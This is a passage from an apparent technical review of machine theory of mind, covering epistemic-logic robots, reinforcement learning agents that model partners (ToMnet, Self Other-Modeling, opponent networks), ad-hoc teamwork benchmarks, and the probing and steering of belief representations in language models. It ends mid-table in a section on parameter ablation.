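A program can also use remembered examples to predict what other agents will do. *Cognitive Machine Theory of Mind* (Nguyen and Gonzalez, 2020) presents CogToM, a model unrelated to the 2026 benchmark of the same name. CogToM uses an existing theory of how people make decisions from experience, and learns about other agents by observing them. In the tests that Mao and colleagues describe, agents had up to 31 steps to reach one of four coloured objects on an 11-by-11 grid, and CogToM accurately predicted their targets and routes after little observation. Nguyen and Gonzalez also adapted the Sally and Anne story to the grid by moving the target partway through. Learning from examples removes the need to write a rule for each situation, but grid agents have far fewer reasons for moving than people do.

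### Beliefs about beliefs

One record per agent is enough for first-order beliefs. To work out where Anne thinks Sally will look, the program also needs a record of what Anne thinks Sally believes. For five people, it would need 5 first-order records, 20 second-order ones and 80 third-order ones. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) found that the earlier systems they reviewed all handled only first-order beliefs.

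Dynamic epistemic logic represents everyone's beliefs in a single structure of possible worlds instead of in separate records. *Seeing is Believing* (Bolander, 2014) works through the Sally and Anne story this way. A possible world is one way things could be, here one location for the marble. In each world, arrows for each agent point to the worlds that agent considers possible. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world their arrows lead to. Before Anne moves the marble, the structure needs only one world, w, with the marble in the basket, and both agents' arrows lead from w back to w.

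An event model represents what has just happened in the same way. It contains two events, "move", which really happened, and "nothing". Anne's arrow leads from "move" back to "move" because she knows what she did. Sally's leads from "move" to "nothing" because she is out of the room. From "nothing", both arrows lead back to "nothing".

To update the structure, the program pairs every world with every event that could happen in it. An agent i has an arrow between two pairs exactly when i had one between the worlds and one between the events:

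(w, e) →ᵢ (v, f) if and only if w →ᵢ v and e →ᵢ f

The result has two worlds:

| World | Marble | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w, move), the actual world | Box | (w, move) | (w, nothing) |
| (w, nothing) | Basket | (w, nothing) | (w, nothing) |

Sally's arrow from the actual world leads to a world where the marble is in the basket, so she believes it is there. Following Anne's arrow and then Sally's also leads to a world with the marble in the basket, so Anne is right about what Sally believes. Following Sally's arrow and then Anne's leads there too, so Sally wrongly thinks Anne believes the marble is in the basket. Answering a third-order question requires following one more arrow but adding no worlds.

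Bolander noticed that this event model itself specifies that Sally misses the move, so the program gives her a false belief even if she never leaves the room. Making her arrow conditional fixes this. The arrow leads from "move" to "move" if she is watching Anne, and to "nothing" if she isn't. The designer can then use the same event model whether Sally leaves or stays.

#### The logic on a robot

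Dissing and Bolander implemented a possible-worlds model of belief on Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Two people stood behind a table with three coloured cubes and three lidded boxes. They could move cubes in and out of the boxes and enter or leave the room. Two external cameras followed them, and software turned what it detected into events such as "A puts the red cube in box 1". Someone could then ask the robot aloud where A believes that B believes a cube is, and it answered by checking the possible worlds in its model.

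The robot passed both first- and higher-order false-belief tasks, and the method has no fixed limit on the order of belief. Dissing and Bolander state that it will provably pass any such task built from the actions it supports, as long as its perception is correct. The proof therefore doesn't cover perception errors, which are the most likely cause of failure. The robot also assumes that everyone in the room sees every action, and that everyone concerned notices when somebody enters or leaves. It would therefore treat a person whose back was turned as having seen an object being moved, and would treat Sally as absent even if she had watched through the keyhole.

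Unlimited nesting of beliefs may also describe people poorly. *Predictive Theory of Mind Models Based on Public Announcement Logic* cites evidence that human reasoning about other minds has an upper limit, and proposes parts of a logic with such a limit. A robot that assumes no limit could correctly infer what follows from who saw what, and still be wrong about a person who did not reason that far.

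### Proposals from 2026

Cuzzolin offers a formal definition of machine theory of mind and a meta-model, meaning a general plan that many specific systems could follow. In the definition, the machine keeps learning a function f that assigns a model m to each agent or class of agents. The model takes a description of the situation and returns "insights", such as the agent's intention, emotional state or probable next decision:

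f : classes of agents → models
m : situations → insights

The meta-model starts with the machine's simulation of itself. Experience then adapts the simulation to kinds of people, and eventually to individuals the machine meets often. When the evidence is ambiguous, the machine forms hypotheses and looks for more evidence. If a friend is tapping on the table, it might ask a careful question to find out whether the friend is bored or worried. Cuzzolin says almost all existing approaches rely on either theory or simulation, which makes Hiatt and Trafton's combination of the two an early exception.

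The definition alone excludes very little. It counts a probable next decision as an insight, so a program that only extrapolates a pedestrian's path would seem to qualify, even though Cuzzolin contrasts theory of mind with programs that predict people's paths without being able to explain them. The accompanying principles are stricter and require, for example, both simulation and hypothesis testing. But the meta-model is a blueprint and has not yet been shown to improve predictions.

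A smaller proposal, by Kim, Islam and Goel, deals with what to do when a record is wrong. It appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), and describes an addition to SAMI, an agent that suggests social connections to students in an online degree at Georgia Tech. SAMI uses a language model to extract facts from students' introductions. If a student writes "I am an AI researcher in Atlanta, but I was born in Seoul", it might wrongly record Seoul as the student's current location.

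When the student objects, a second, metacognitive layer examines the first. It uses a description of the first layer's tasks to find the step that caused the error, looks up a repair for that step in a library, changes the entry to Atlanta and explains the correction to the student. In a test on 20 synthetic cases, it completed 15 revisions. Kim and colleagues built the library from errors that had occurred in SAMI's use and drew the test cases from real user data and observed errors, so the test provides little evidence about how the system handles new kinds of mistake. The repair also depends on the student noticing the problem. The entries in the example are facts about the student, not the student's beliefs, so this is theory of mind only in a loose sense.

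### Where belief records fail

The hardest step in the loop is deciding who perceived what, and most of the demonstrations simplified it. Leonardo's partners and the objects had markers on them, and Pepper's cubes and boxes had printed tags. The ACT-R model received its visual information directly from a simulator. The robot scenes involved two or three people, a few containers and a short script. The demonstrations show that the reasoning works when the belief record is correct, but not how often a robot would produce a correct record in an ordinary kitchen or office.

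Leonardo's filter treats an event as either visible to a person or not, so someone who faces the box while reading a message counts as having seen the swap. If Sally learns of the move from a phone call, a purely visual record misses it. Either error stays in the record until the program observes something that contradicts it, and until then the prediction includes no indication of uncertainty. A robot could limit the effect of these errors by storing the reason for each entry, such as "in the room, facing the table", so that a person could check it.

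Some situations fall outside the rules. Leonardo can recognise a goal only if one of its own schemas leads to it, and it settles on a single goal without keeping alternatives. Breazeal and colleagues acknowledge that more complex settings would need several hypotheses with probabilities, which inverse planning provides. Pepper's guarantee covers only moving cubes and entering or leaving, so a note on the table that reads "I moved it" would need a new kind of action. Gurney and colleagues observe that most agents of this kind also need explicit cues, chosen in advance, to start reasoning about minds.

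Extending the rules takes work because many of them fit only one setting. Leonardo matches a lock to its box by checking that they are less than 20 centimetres apart, a test that would fail in a row of small lockers. Hiatt and Trafton say that the rules their model learns to choose between are fairly task-specific, though they expect practice on varied tasks to produce broader ones.

The number of possible worlds can grow quickly. In Dissing and Bolander's method, each action makes two copies of the existing worlds, one for agents who saw the action and one for those who did not, so ten actions could turn one world into 1,024. The program discards any world that no chain of arrows reaches from the actual one, so simple stories stay small. The robot's version of Sally and Anne ends with two worlds. The number can grow much faster when several people miss different events. A robot that plans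 ahead also has to compare many possible futures. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) presents an algorithm that reduces this work by keeping one representative of each group of indistinguishable belief states.

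## Reinforcement learning agents with and without a model of others

The designers of Leonardo and Pepper had to write rules for each kind of event, but other researchers have left more of this work to training. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) to earn more reward. Designers can give such an agent a learned module for modelling others, or train it for reward alone and check afterwards whether a model of others has emerged. Researchers have tried both designs in similar small games, so they are easier to compare.

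The default is to have no module. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh (2025), in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, note that most multi-agent systems bundle the other agents with the environment. If π(o | s) is the probability that the other agent takes action o in state s, the learner faces an environment with these transition probabilities:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σₒ π(o | s) · T(s′ | s, a, o)

The sum averages over the other agent's possible actions. As long as that agent keeps the same policy, this is an ordinary single-agent problem that standard methods can solve. If the other agent changes its policy, or an unfamiliar agent replaces it, the learner's environment changes without warning.

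### The three networks in ToMnet

ToMnet, which Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Machine Theory of Mind*, only watches other agents and predicts what they will do. It has three parts:

- The character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total describes what is lasting about the agent, such as its favourite object.
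- The mental state network reads the current episode so far, along with the character summary, and produces a second summary of the agent's present state.
- The prediction network takes both summaries and the current layout of the grid. It outputs probabilities for the agent's next action, the objects it will pick up and the squares it will visit.

The designers chose this division between character and mental state, but training determines what the numbers in each summary mean. It adjusts all three networks together to reduce prediction errors. Because ToMnet is trained on a few episodes from each of many agents, it learns to summarize a new agent from only a few episodes. In Bayesian terms, its weights hold the prior and its summaries hold the posterior, but the designers don't have to write a forward model of how agents plan.

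The tests used an 11-by-11 grid with random walls and four coloured objects. In one test, a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took the closest object. If an agent had previously made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange again from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model drew similar conclusions from effort, but its designers had written the penalties for walking into it.

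In a harder test, the agents were themselves neural networks. Some were blind, some saw a 5-by-5 window around themselves but had no memory, and some had both the window and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and predicted the behaviour of 120 others. The table gives the prediction error for the new agents with different parts of ToMnet in place. The columns use different scales.

| Parts present | Next action | Objects picked up | Squares visited |
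|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| All three | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested the full system with summaries of the wrong agent. Its error in predicting the next action rose from 0.73 to 1.69 with the wrong character summary and to 1.20 with the wrong mental state summary, so the prediction network relied on both.

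In the harder test, the researchers could find little structure in the eight numbers of the character summary until they added a penalty for storing more information than necessary. Two of the numbers then separated the three kinds of agent, and two others separated agents by favourite object. The researchers also discovered from the summaries that the agents without memory fell into two groups, which followed the walls in opposite directions.

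### A false-belief test on a grid

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues made the agents reach a star before collecting their favourite object. When an agent stepped on the star, the four objects had a 10% chance of swapping places. An agent with a 5-by-5 window could see changes up to two squares away. If the swap happened further away, it did not affect the agent's next move. ToMnet could always see the whole grid.

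In a staged version of the Sally and Anne story, the agent first saw its favourite object, a blue square, and then moved away from it to the star. If the square then moved while the agent could see it, the agent became much less likely to turn back to the old location, but if the square moved while out of view, the agent turned back as before. ToMnet predicted both patterns. In a wider sample of mazes it was less precise and wrongly predicted that swaps out of an agent's sight would have some effect on its next move.

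ToMnet made similar predictions even when it had never seen a swap in training. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an understanding of false beliefs can arise simply from observing competent agents with a limited view, and do not attribute it to ToMnet's architecture. But each agent saw only a square window centred on itself, so any change it could not see was also far away. A network that had only learned that distant objects rarely affect an agent's next move would make much the same predictions, including the blurred boundary. The researchers also trained ToMnet on agents with windows of different sizes, and it inferred from each agent's past behaviour the distance within which a swap could affect that agent. ToMnet was therefore not using a single distance rule for all agents, but it may have learned a separate rule for each.

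Another version of ToMnet predicted agents' beliefs directly. The researchers trained the observed agents to output, at every step, the probability that each object was in each of the 121 squares or absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these probabilities from the agents' movements. Swapping objects changed ToMnet's predictions only when the agent could see the swap.

This makes the attributed belief easy to read, but it needs training labels that people rarely supply. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method will scale in this form. The agents' statements also did not influence their actions, so ToMnet could predict a statement correctly and still be wrong about what was guiding the agent.

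ToMnet also needs a lot of data. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, cited by Mao and colleagues, criticised it for taking 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day.

*ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, using one model to make predictions about several types of agent from the viewpoints of different observers. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a simpler network in Overcooked, a game in which players cook and deliver meals together. The designers list possible intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the game supplies the correct labels for training. Anyone can read the output, but the network can't output an intention that isn't on the list, a weakness it shares with inverse planning.

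### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a model of others inside an agent that acts. Their method, Self Other-Modeling, is a learned version of simulation. The agent's network takes the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other player's goal, and outputs an action. After the other player moves, the agent runs the same network from that player's position and looks for the goal that best explains the move:

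estimated goal = the z that maximises P(observed move | other player's position, z)

The agent revises its estimate of the other agent's goal in ten small adjustments after each move, then uses the new estimate to choose its own action. The designers specified only that the hidden variable is a goal. The link between goals and actions comes from the agent's own training.

The first of three test games had coins in three colours. Each player had a secret colour, and at the end both received

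(coins in the first player's colour)² + (coins in the second player's colour)² − (coins in the third colour)²

A player who works out its partner's colour can collect coins of that colour and avoid the harmful third colour. The researchers compared their Self Other-Modeling agent with one that had no model of the other player and with two that learned to predict the other player's next move. The two predictors were right about half the time, but collected as many harmful coins as coins in their partner's colour. Self Other-Modeling agents collected clearly more of their partner's colour. Predicting a partner's moves was therefore not enough for an agent to make use of the partner's goal.

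In the second game, two players competed for scarce ingredients. The Self Other-Modeling agent won about 75–80% of its games against agents without goal inference, which won 15–20%. An agent that was told its opponent's goal beat the Self Other-Modeling agent by a large margin. In the third game, one player had to stand on a switch to open the door to the other's goal. The Self Other-Modeling agent's advantage over the two predictors was smaller, partly because it took longer to infer the goal. Across the three games, its estimate settled on the right goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

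The method assumes that the other player would act as the agent would in the same position. This held in the switch game because every agent learned both roles. Raileanu and colleagues leave two cases to future work: players who differ from the agent, and partners it first meets at test time.

### Networks for modelling opponents

An agent can also adapt to its opponent without inferring a goal. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used one network to read the state of the game and another to read statistics about the opponent, such as its latest move and how often it had approached the goal. In the more successful of their two designs, several "experts" estimate the value of each action, and the opponent network decides how much weight each one gets:

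Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Qᵢ(s, a)

When the opponent defends, the weights can shift towards experts whose estimates suit play against a defender. No one specifies what each expert is for.

The researchers tested it in a simple soccer game and in quiz bowl, a trivia contest in which players can buzz in before a question ends. The soccer opponent randomly chose to attack or defend in each match, and the quiz opponents were records of human players. In quiz bowl, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5.

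| Module | Measure | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Other-Modeling | Share of ingredient games won in direct play | 15–20% | 75–80% |
| Opponent network | Average soccer reward | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Opponent network | Average quiz reward | 0.95 | 1.29 |

In quiz bowl, the opponent network helped most against unusual opponents. Most players buzzed in the second quarter of the question, and the agent without the network had adapted to them. Against players who waited until the last quarter, that agent buzzed too early and lost 1.01 points on average, while the agent with the network gained 0.56. In soccer, nearly all the gain from the network came in games against the attacking opponent.

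The separate module may not be the only cause of these gains. He and colleagues list the opponent statistics as inputs to the opponent network but not to the plain agent, so the better agent probably also had more information. Training the network explicitly to predict the opponent's actions had mixed effects. In quiz bowl, it raised the reward of the simpler design from 1.04 to 1.34 but lowered that of the design with experts from 1.29 to 1.00.

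### What agents trained only for reward represent

An agent without a separate module for modelling others may still store information about them. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for such information in a game where three such agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding and were rewarded for covering them. They trained linear probes on the activations inside each agent's network to predict where the other agents would end up.

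Probes on the first hidden layer predicted another agent's final landmark with 50–70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Probes were less accurate on the second hidden layer and on the raw observations, and no better than chance on the network's output. The first layer therefore seems to make the information more explicit, and later layers seem to discard some of it. These networks had no memory, so they could not have learned anything about a partner from its earlier moves.

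Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. The agents try to go to different landmarks, and the probes could also decode an agent's own destination from its activations. A probe could then rule out that landmark and guess between the other two, which would give it up to 50% accuracy without any information about the other agents. Accuracies near 70% are harder to explain this way.

Comparing probes on activations with probes on raw input is still a useful precaution, because it shows whether the agent or the probe computed the information being probed for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this comparison when probing for an agent's own plans in a box-pushing game.

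Matiisen and colleagues also found that agents trained together settle into habits. In one training run, whenever the three agents covered all the landmarks, the third agent was at the same landmark 99% of the time. A probe could therefore score well by always giving the same answer, so for the main test the researchers shuffled the agents' order in each episode.

The habits also made the agents work poorly with unfamiliar partners. The researchers paired the third agent with two simple agents that always went to fixed landmarks. The team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when the simple agents left the third agent's favourite free, but in only 5% and 2% when they left one of the other two. Teams of agents that had trained together covered all three in 48% of episodes. Shuffling the agents during training made them about equally successful with familiar and unfamiliar partners.

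This test measured task success, not probe accuracy. An agent that went to an occupied landmark may have failed to represent where the others were going, or may have represented it and gone there anyway.

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) followed up on this with agents that had memory and partners that worked at different speeds. Probes could not read a partner's speed from an agent's activations at the start of an episode, but they could later, although nobody had trained the agent to represent it. This information was much weaker in agents that could not influence which task their partner took on. Their activations revealed even less about partners' abilities than those of agents trained with a single partner. Training with varied partners was therefore not enough for an agent to model them well, because it also needed a use for the information.

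### Inferring a co-player's strategy in context

Recent work gives agents a longer history of the game. A sequence model, such as a transformer or a recurrent network, takes this history as input and chooses the next action. If its behaviour improves as the history grows while its weights stay fixed, it is learning in context.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, studied this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, for 100 rounds, and receive these rewards:

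| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Agent defects | 2 | 0 |

The learning agents played half of their games against another learner. In the other half, their opponent followed a fixed strategy, with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents did not know who their opponent was.

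A smaller version of this problem shows why this kind of training can produce an agent that infers its opponent's strategy without a module built for that purpose. Suppose half of the opponents always cooperate and half play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move.

- An agent that always cooperates earns 100 against either opponent.
- An agent that always defects earns 200 against the first and 2 against the second, an average of 101.
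- An agent that defects once and then cooperates once can use the opponent's second move to tell them apart. If it then defects against the first kind and cooperates with the second, it earns 199 and 99, an average of 149.

Training for reward alone favours the third agent. To behave that way, it needs activations that differ according to the opponent's second move, and these serve as a simple model of the opponent. In general, the best action in this setting maximises

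Σₖ P(opponent k | history) · Q(history, action, k)

An agent does not need to calculate these probabilities explicitly, but it has to keep any information from the history that affects which action is best. It would not need the history if the opponent were always the same, because the weights could store the right response, or if it were given the opponent's identity.

In experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents trained in a mixed population learned to cooperate with each other. When they trained only against another learner, or were given their opponent's strategy or type at the start, they ended in mutual defection.

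The proposed explanation for the cooperation has three steps. First, an agent trained on the fixed strategies learned to recognise its opponent and find the best response within a game. A new agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, then exploited this adaptability by steering the first agent into cooperating while keeping a larger share of the reward. When two of these exploiters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Earlier methods produced similar behaviour by building in assumptions about how the other player learns or by assigning slow and fast learners different roles.

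The evidence comes from one game with two actions. With one of the two training algorithms, some pairs of exploiters eventually returned to mutual defection.

### Unfamiliar partners

Since about 2020, the standard tests of cooperation with strangers have been two games, Overcooked and Hanabi. Carroll and colleagues popularised Overcooked in 2019 as a test of coordination between AI agents and people. In Hanabi, a card game, players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only limited hints. Agents that train together can develop private codes, in which a hint about red cards might mean "play your newest card". Cross-play exposes these codes by pairing agents from separate training runs, which may have settled on different ones. In 2020, Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, which discourages private codes by relabelling interchangeable features, such as card colours, during training.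 Matiisen and colleagues shuffle agents for a similar reason.

Researchers have also trained agents with larger and more varied populations of partners. *CooT* (2025) notes that these methods need a lot of training interaction to cover different behaviours, and instead proposes a transformer that adapts to a new partner in context.

In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of adaptation in OvercookedV2, where players see only part of the kitchen. They trained sequence models on about 150 million steps of play with 80 partners that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The test partners instead followed hand-written rules, and ranged from cooks that did little on their own to cooks that could complete orders without help. The table shows average rewards for three training methods and for an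 agent that acted at random.

| Agent | New partners, familiar kitchens | New partners, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation, which imitates other agents' learning histories | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which imitates expert actions | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| AMAGO-Offline, which learns to maximise reward from recorded play | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Even these scores overstate the trained agents' ability, because much of the reward came from partners that did the work themselves. With the most self-sufficient partners, an agent acting at random earned 35 to 40 points in four of the six familiar kitchens. With the least self-sufficient partners, the two imitation-trained agents earned nothing in those four kitchens. In another kitchen they scored −18.0 and −23.4, compared with 0 for random actions, which suggests they were getting in their partners'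 way.

The agents' scores also did not rise over 100 episodes with the same partner. Longer histories and larger models helped only a little, and showing the agents their partner's actions had mixed effects. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models were not inferring who they were playing with, and suggest adding explicit modules for this.

This is consistent with the prisoner's dilemma result. Weis and colleagues drew their fixed opponents from the full range of strategies that respond to the previous round, so new opponents were never very different from those in training, whereas the Overcooked partners were deliberately unlike the training partners. This difference may not fully explain the results, because Jing and colleagues report that the failure persisted in further tests, including some with new partners trained by reinforcement learning. Overcooked agents also have to cook,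 and an unfamiliar partner can lead them into situations they never met in training. A low score can therefore reflect poor cooking as well as a poor model of the partner.

A better representation of partners does not reliably fix this. In *Shaping Persistent Representations from Independent Interactions* (2026), a training method called relation alignment made partners' behaviour easier to read from Overcooked agents' activations. When the agents had their full history with a partner, rewards with familiar partners rose in all three training runs, by 4.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points. With new partners, rewards rose by 9.3 and 0.7 points in two runs and fell by 13.3 points in the third.

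The designs with modules were given easier tests. ToMnet was tested on new agents, but they were produced by the same training procedures as the agents it had learned from. In a simpler experiment with agents that moved at random, its predictions got worse when the new agents came from a different population. The soccer opponent used the same two modes in training and testing, and Self Other-Modeling agents played with partners they had trained with. These experiments therefore can't show whether a module would have done better than the sequence models in Overcooked.

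### Adapting to behaviour or representing beliefs

An agent can adapt well to a partner without representing what the partner believes. The fixed opponents in the prisoner's dilemma are lists of five probabilities and have no beliefs. In the coin game, the players' goals are secret, but both players see the whole board. The landmark agents also know where everything is, and the partner's speed in the 2025 probing study is an ability rather than a belief. Success in these experiments is evidence that agents can infer goals, habits or abilities, but not that they can represent false beliefs.

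To test for beliefs, an experiment has to keep the partner's past behaviour the same and vary only what the partner has seen. Suppose a cook always fetches onions from the left counter. The onions then move to the right counter, and the cook either sees this or has a screen in the way. An agent that predicts where the cook will go next could be relying on any of three things:

| What the agent relies on | Cook saw the onions move | Cook missed it |
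|---|---|---|
| The cook's habit | Left | Left |
| Where the onions are | Right | Right |
| Where the cook thinks they are | Right | Left |

Only an agent that accounts for what the cook saw gets both cases right. ToMnet's swap test is similar but uses distance instead of a screen. With a screen, the onions could move at the same distance from the cook in both cases, so a rule based on distance would not be enough. OvercookedV2 already limits what each player can see, so it would suit such a test.

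The agent should also have to act on its prediction, for example by bringing the onions to a cook who is about to look in the wrong place. Activation patching between the two games, which differ only in what the cook saw, could then test whether the agent's help depends on information about the cook's belief.

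## What probes find about beliefs inside language models

Probes can decode a partner's destination from the activations of game-playing agents trained only for reward. Researchers have used the same method to look for where language models represent the beliefs of characters in stories. Stories suit this work because changing one sentence can give a character a false belief.

### One probe for the belief and one for the truth

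*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories from BigToM, a published set of questions about belief. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and gave it two labels, one for whether the statement is true and one for whether the main character believes it.

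They trained a separate linear probe for each label. A linear probe multiplies every number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

P(label is "yes") = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible and leaves the language model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on stories that were not used in training.

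Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The truth probe has learned the weights (2, 0), the belief probe has learned (0, 3), and b is 0 for both.

| Noor sees the swap | Statement | Activation | Truth probe | Belief probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Almond milk | (2, 1) | 98%, true | 95%, believed |
| Yes | Oat milk | (−2, −1) | 2%, false | 5%, not believed |
| No | Almond milk | (2, −1) | 98%, true | 5%, not believed |
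| No | Oat milk | (−2, 1) | 2%, false | 95%, believed |

Both probes are right in all four cases, so this activation contains Noor's belief separately from the truth.

### Ruling out word cues

The truth label is easy to predict from the text. The statement about almond milk is true in both versions, so a probe could succeed by detecting that a statement matches the latest change in the story. The belief label is harder to predict because neither the statement nor whether Noor saw the swap is enough alone, and a weighted sum of those two cues can get at most three of the four cases right. If a linear probe does much better than 75% on such a balanced set, the language model must therefore have already combined the cues.

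Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, ran the standard control of training probes on shuffled labels, and these probes did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that their ordinary probes were not relying on spurious patterns, but the control can't establish this, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to any word cue as well as their link to a real representation of belief. In another control, they reduced each activation to between two and 1,000 of its main directions of variation, and the probes generally kept most of their accuracy. This reduction leaves a probe less room to fit noise, but a word cue could also survive it.

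Varying the stories themselves is a stronger control. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tests models' answers on 192 passages, each of which mentions two locations twice each. The passages vary which location comes first and which comes last, independently of what the character knows. A probe that relied on the most recently mentioned location would fail on half of them.

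### Which layers, and which models

Zhu and colleagues probed every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token of the statement. Probes on many heads across the layers accurately predicted whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether the character believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. On some middle-layer heads, a single probe could also sort statements into all four combinations of true or false and believed or not. The researchers found similar belief directions in a second model, DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

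Accuracies just above 80% are not far above the 75% limit for the two simple cues, and choosing the best of many probes tends to inflate its measured accuracy slightly. Other evidence supports the interpretation that the probes detect beliefs. Zhu and colleagues traced which words most affected the joint direction for belief and truth. Those words described the character's desire and first action, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A person would need much the same information to work out the character's belief.

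Bortoletto and colleagues extended the work to 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They probed each layer's output activations instead of single attention heads. The probes could read truth from early layers, and they reached 95% accuracy even on the smallest model. This suggests that predicting this label requires little understanding of the story.

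Belief appeared later, with accuracy low in the early layers and higher in the middle ones. It also depended on the model:

- Accuracy reached around 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which had seen roughly a seventh as much text.
- Training to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B and 26 in Pythia-6.9B. This brought each of them level with, or above, an untuned model about twice its size.
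- In Llama-2-70B, the same kind of training made little difference.

Small changes to the prompt also affected how accurately probes read the character's belief. Adding ten random tokens before the statement lowered accuracy, as did adding an irrelevant statement from another story. Specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story also lowered it, though the researchers had expected this to help. Telling the model what the character believed at the start raised accuracy. The truth probes stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher throughout. Ten random tokens should not disrupt a representation that reliably tracks Noor's belief, so these models seem to hold the belief in a form that depends partly on the surrounding text.

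### Steering answers with a probe's weights

A probe's weights also define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers can use for steering. Zhu and colleagues selected the heads with the most accurate probes and changed their output as the model answered:

new output = old output + α · s · d

Here d is the direction, s is the usual spread of activations along it, and α sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of BigToM belief questions each model then answered correctly. The last column counts stories in which the model was right about both versions.

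| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral | Random | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral | Towards "the character believes it" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Mistral | Away from "it is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Mistral | Towards "believed but untrue" | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek | Random | 72 | 49 | 40 |
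| DeepSeek | Towards "believed but untrue" | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering Mistral along the direction that best indicates what the character believes had almost no effect on its answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the truth may have overwhelmed it. Steering towards "believed but untrue" nearly doubled the number of stories that Mistral got right in both versions. In DeepSeek, it mostly fixed errors on one version while causing errors on the other, as would happen if it simply made the model favour the older state of the world.

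Applying the direction found with the belief questions to questions about what the character would do next raised Mistral's score on both versions from 26% to 33%. This suggests that the direction is not tied to one form of question. It does not show that the direction is specific to minds, because "believed but untrue" also describes an outdated statement.

Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method, contrastive activation addition, which needs no probe. For each story they subtracted the activation produced with an unwanted answer from the activation produced with the wanted one, and averaged the differences:

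v = average of [activation with wanted answer − activation with unwanted answer]

Adding v to Llama-2-13B-chat raised its score on both versions from 47% to 91%, compared with 59% for the probe-based method. On questions that ask for a belief given the character's actions, the score rose from 31% to 87%. Accuracy rose for both true and false beliefs, so the gain did not come only from a shift towards the older state.

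But v may contain a general preference for correct answers as well as anything about perspective. Steering also improved every model's results in a control task where the story included an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes the drink. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does no harm elsewhere. It also suggests that some of the benefit is unrelated to false beliefs, since nobody in these stories has missed anything important.

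### Damaging a few parameters

Researchers can also remove something from a model and see which abilities suffer. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a change to each parameter would increase a model's error on theory-of-mind stories. They took the most sensitive parameters, excluded those that mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each remaining sensitive parameter with the average value of the other parameters in its matrix. They tried replacing different fractions of the model's parameters, up to 0.005%, and reported the fraction that lowered each model's theory-of-mind scores most. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

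In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Theory-of-mind score, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
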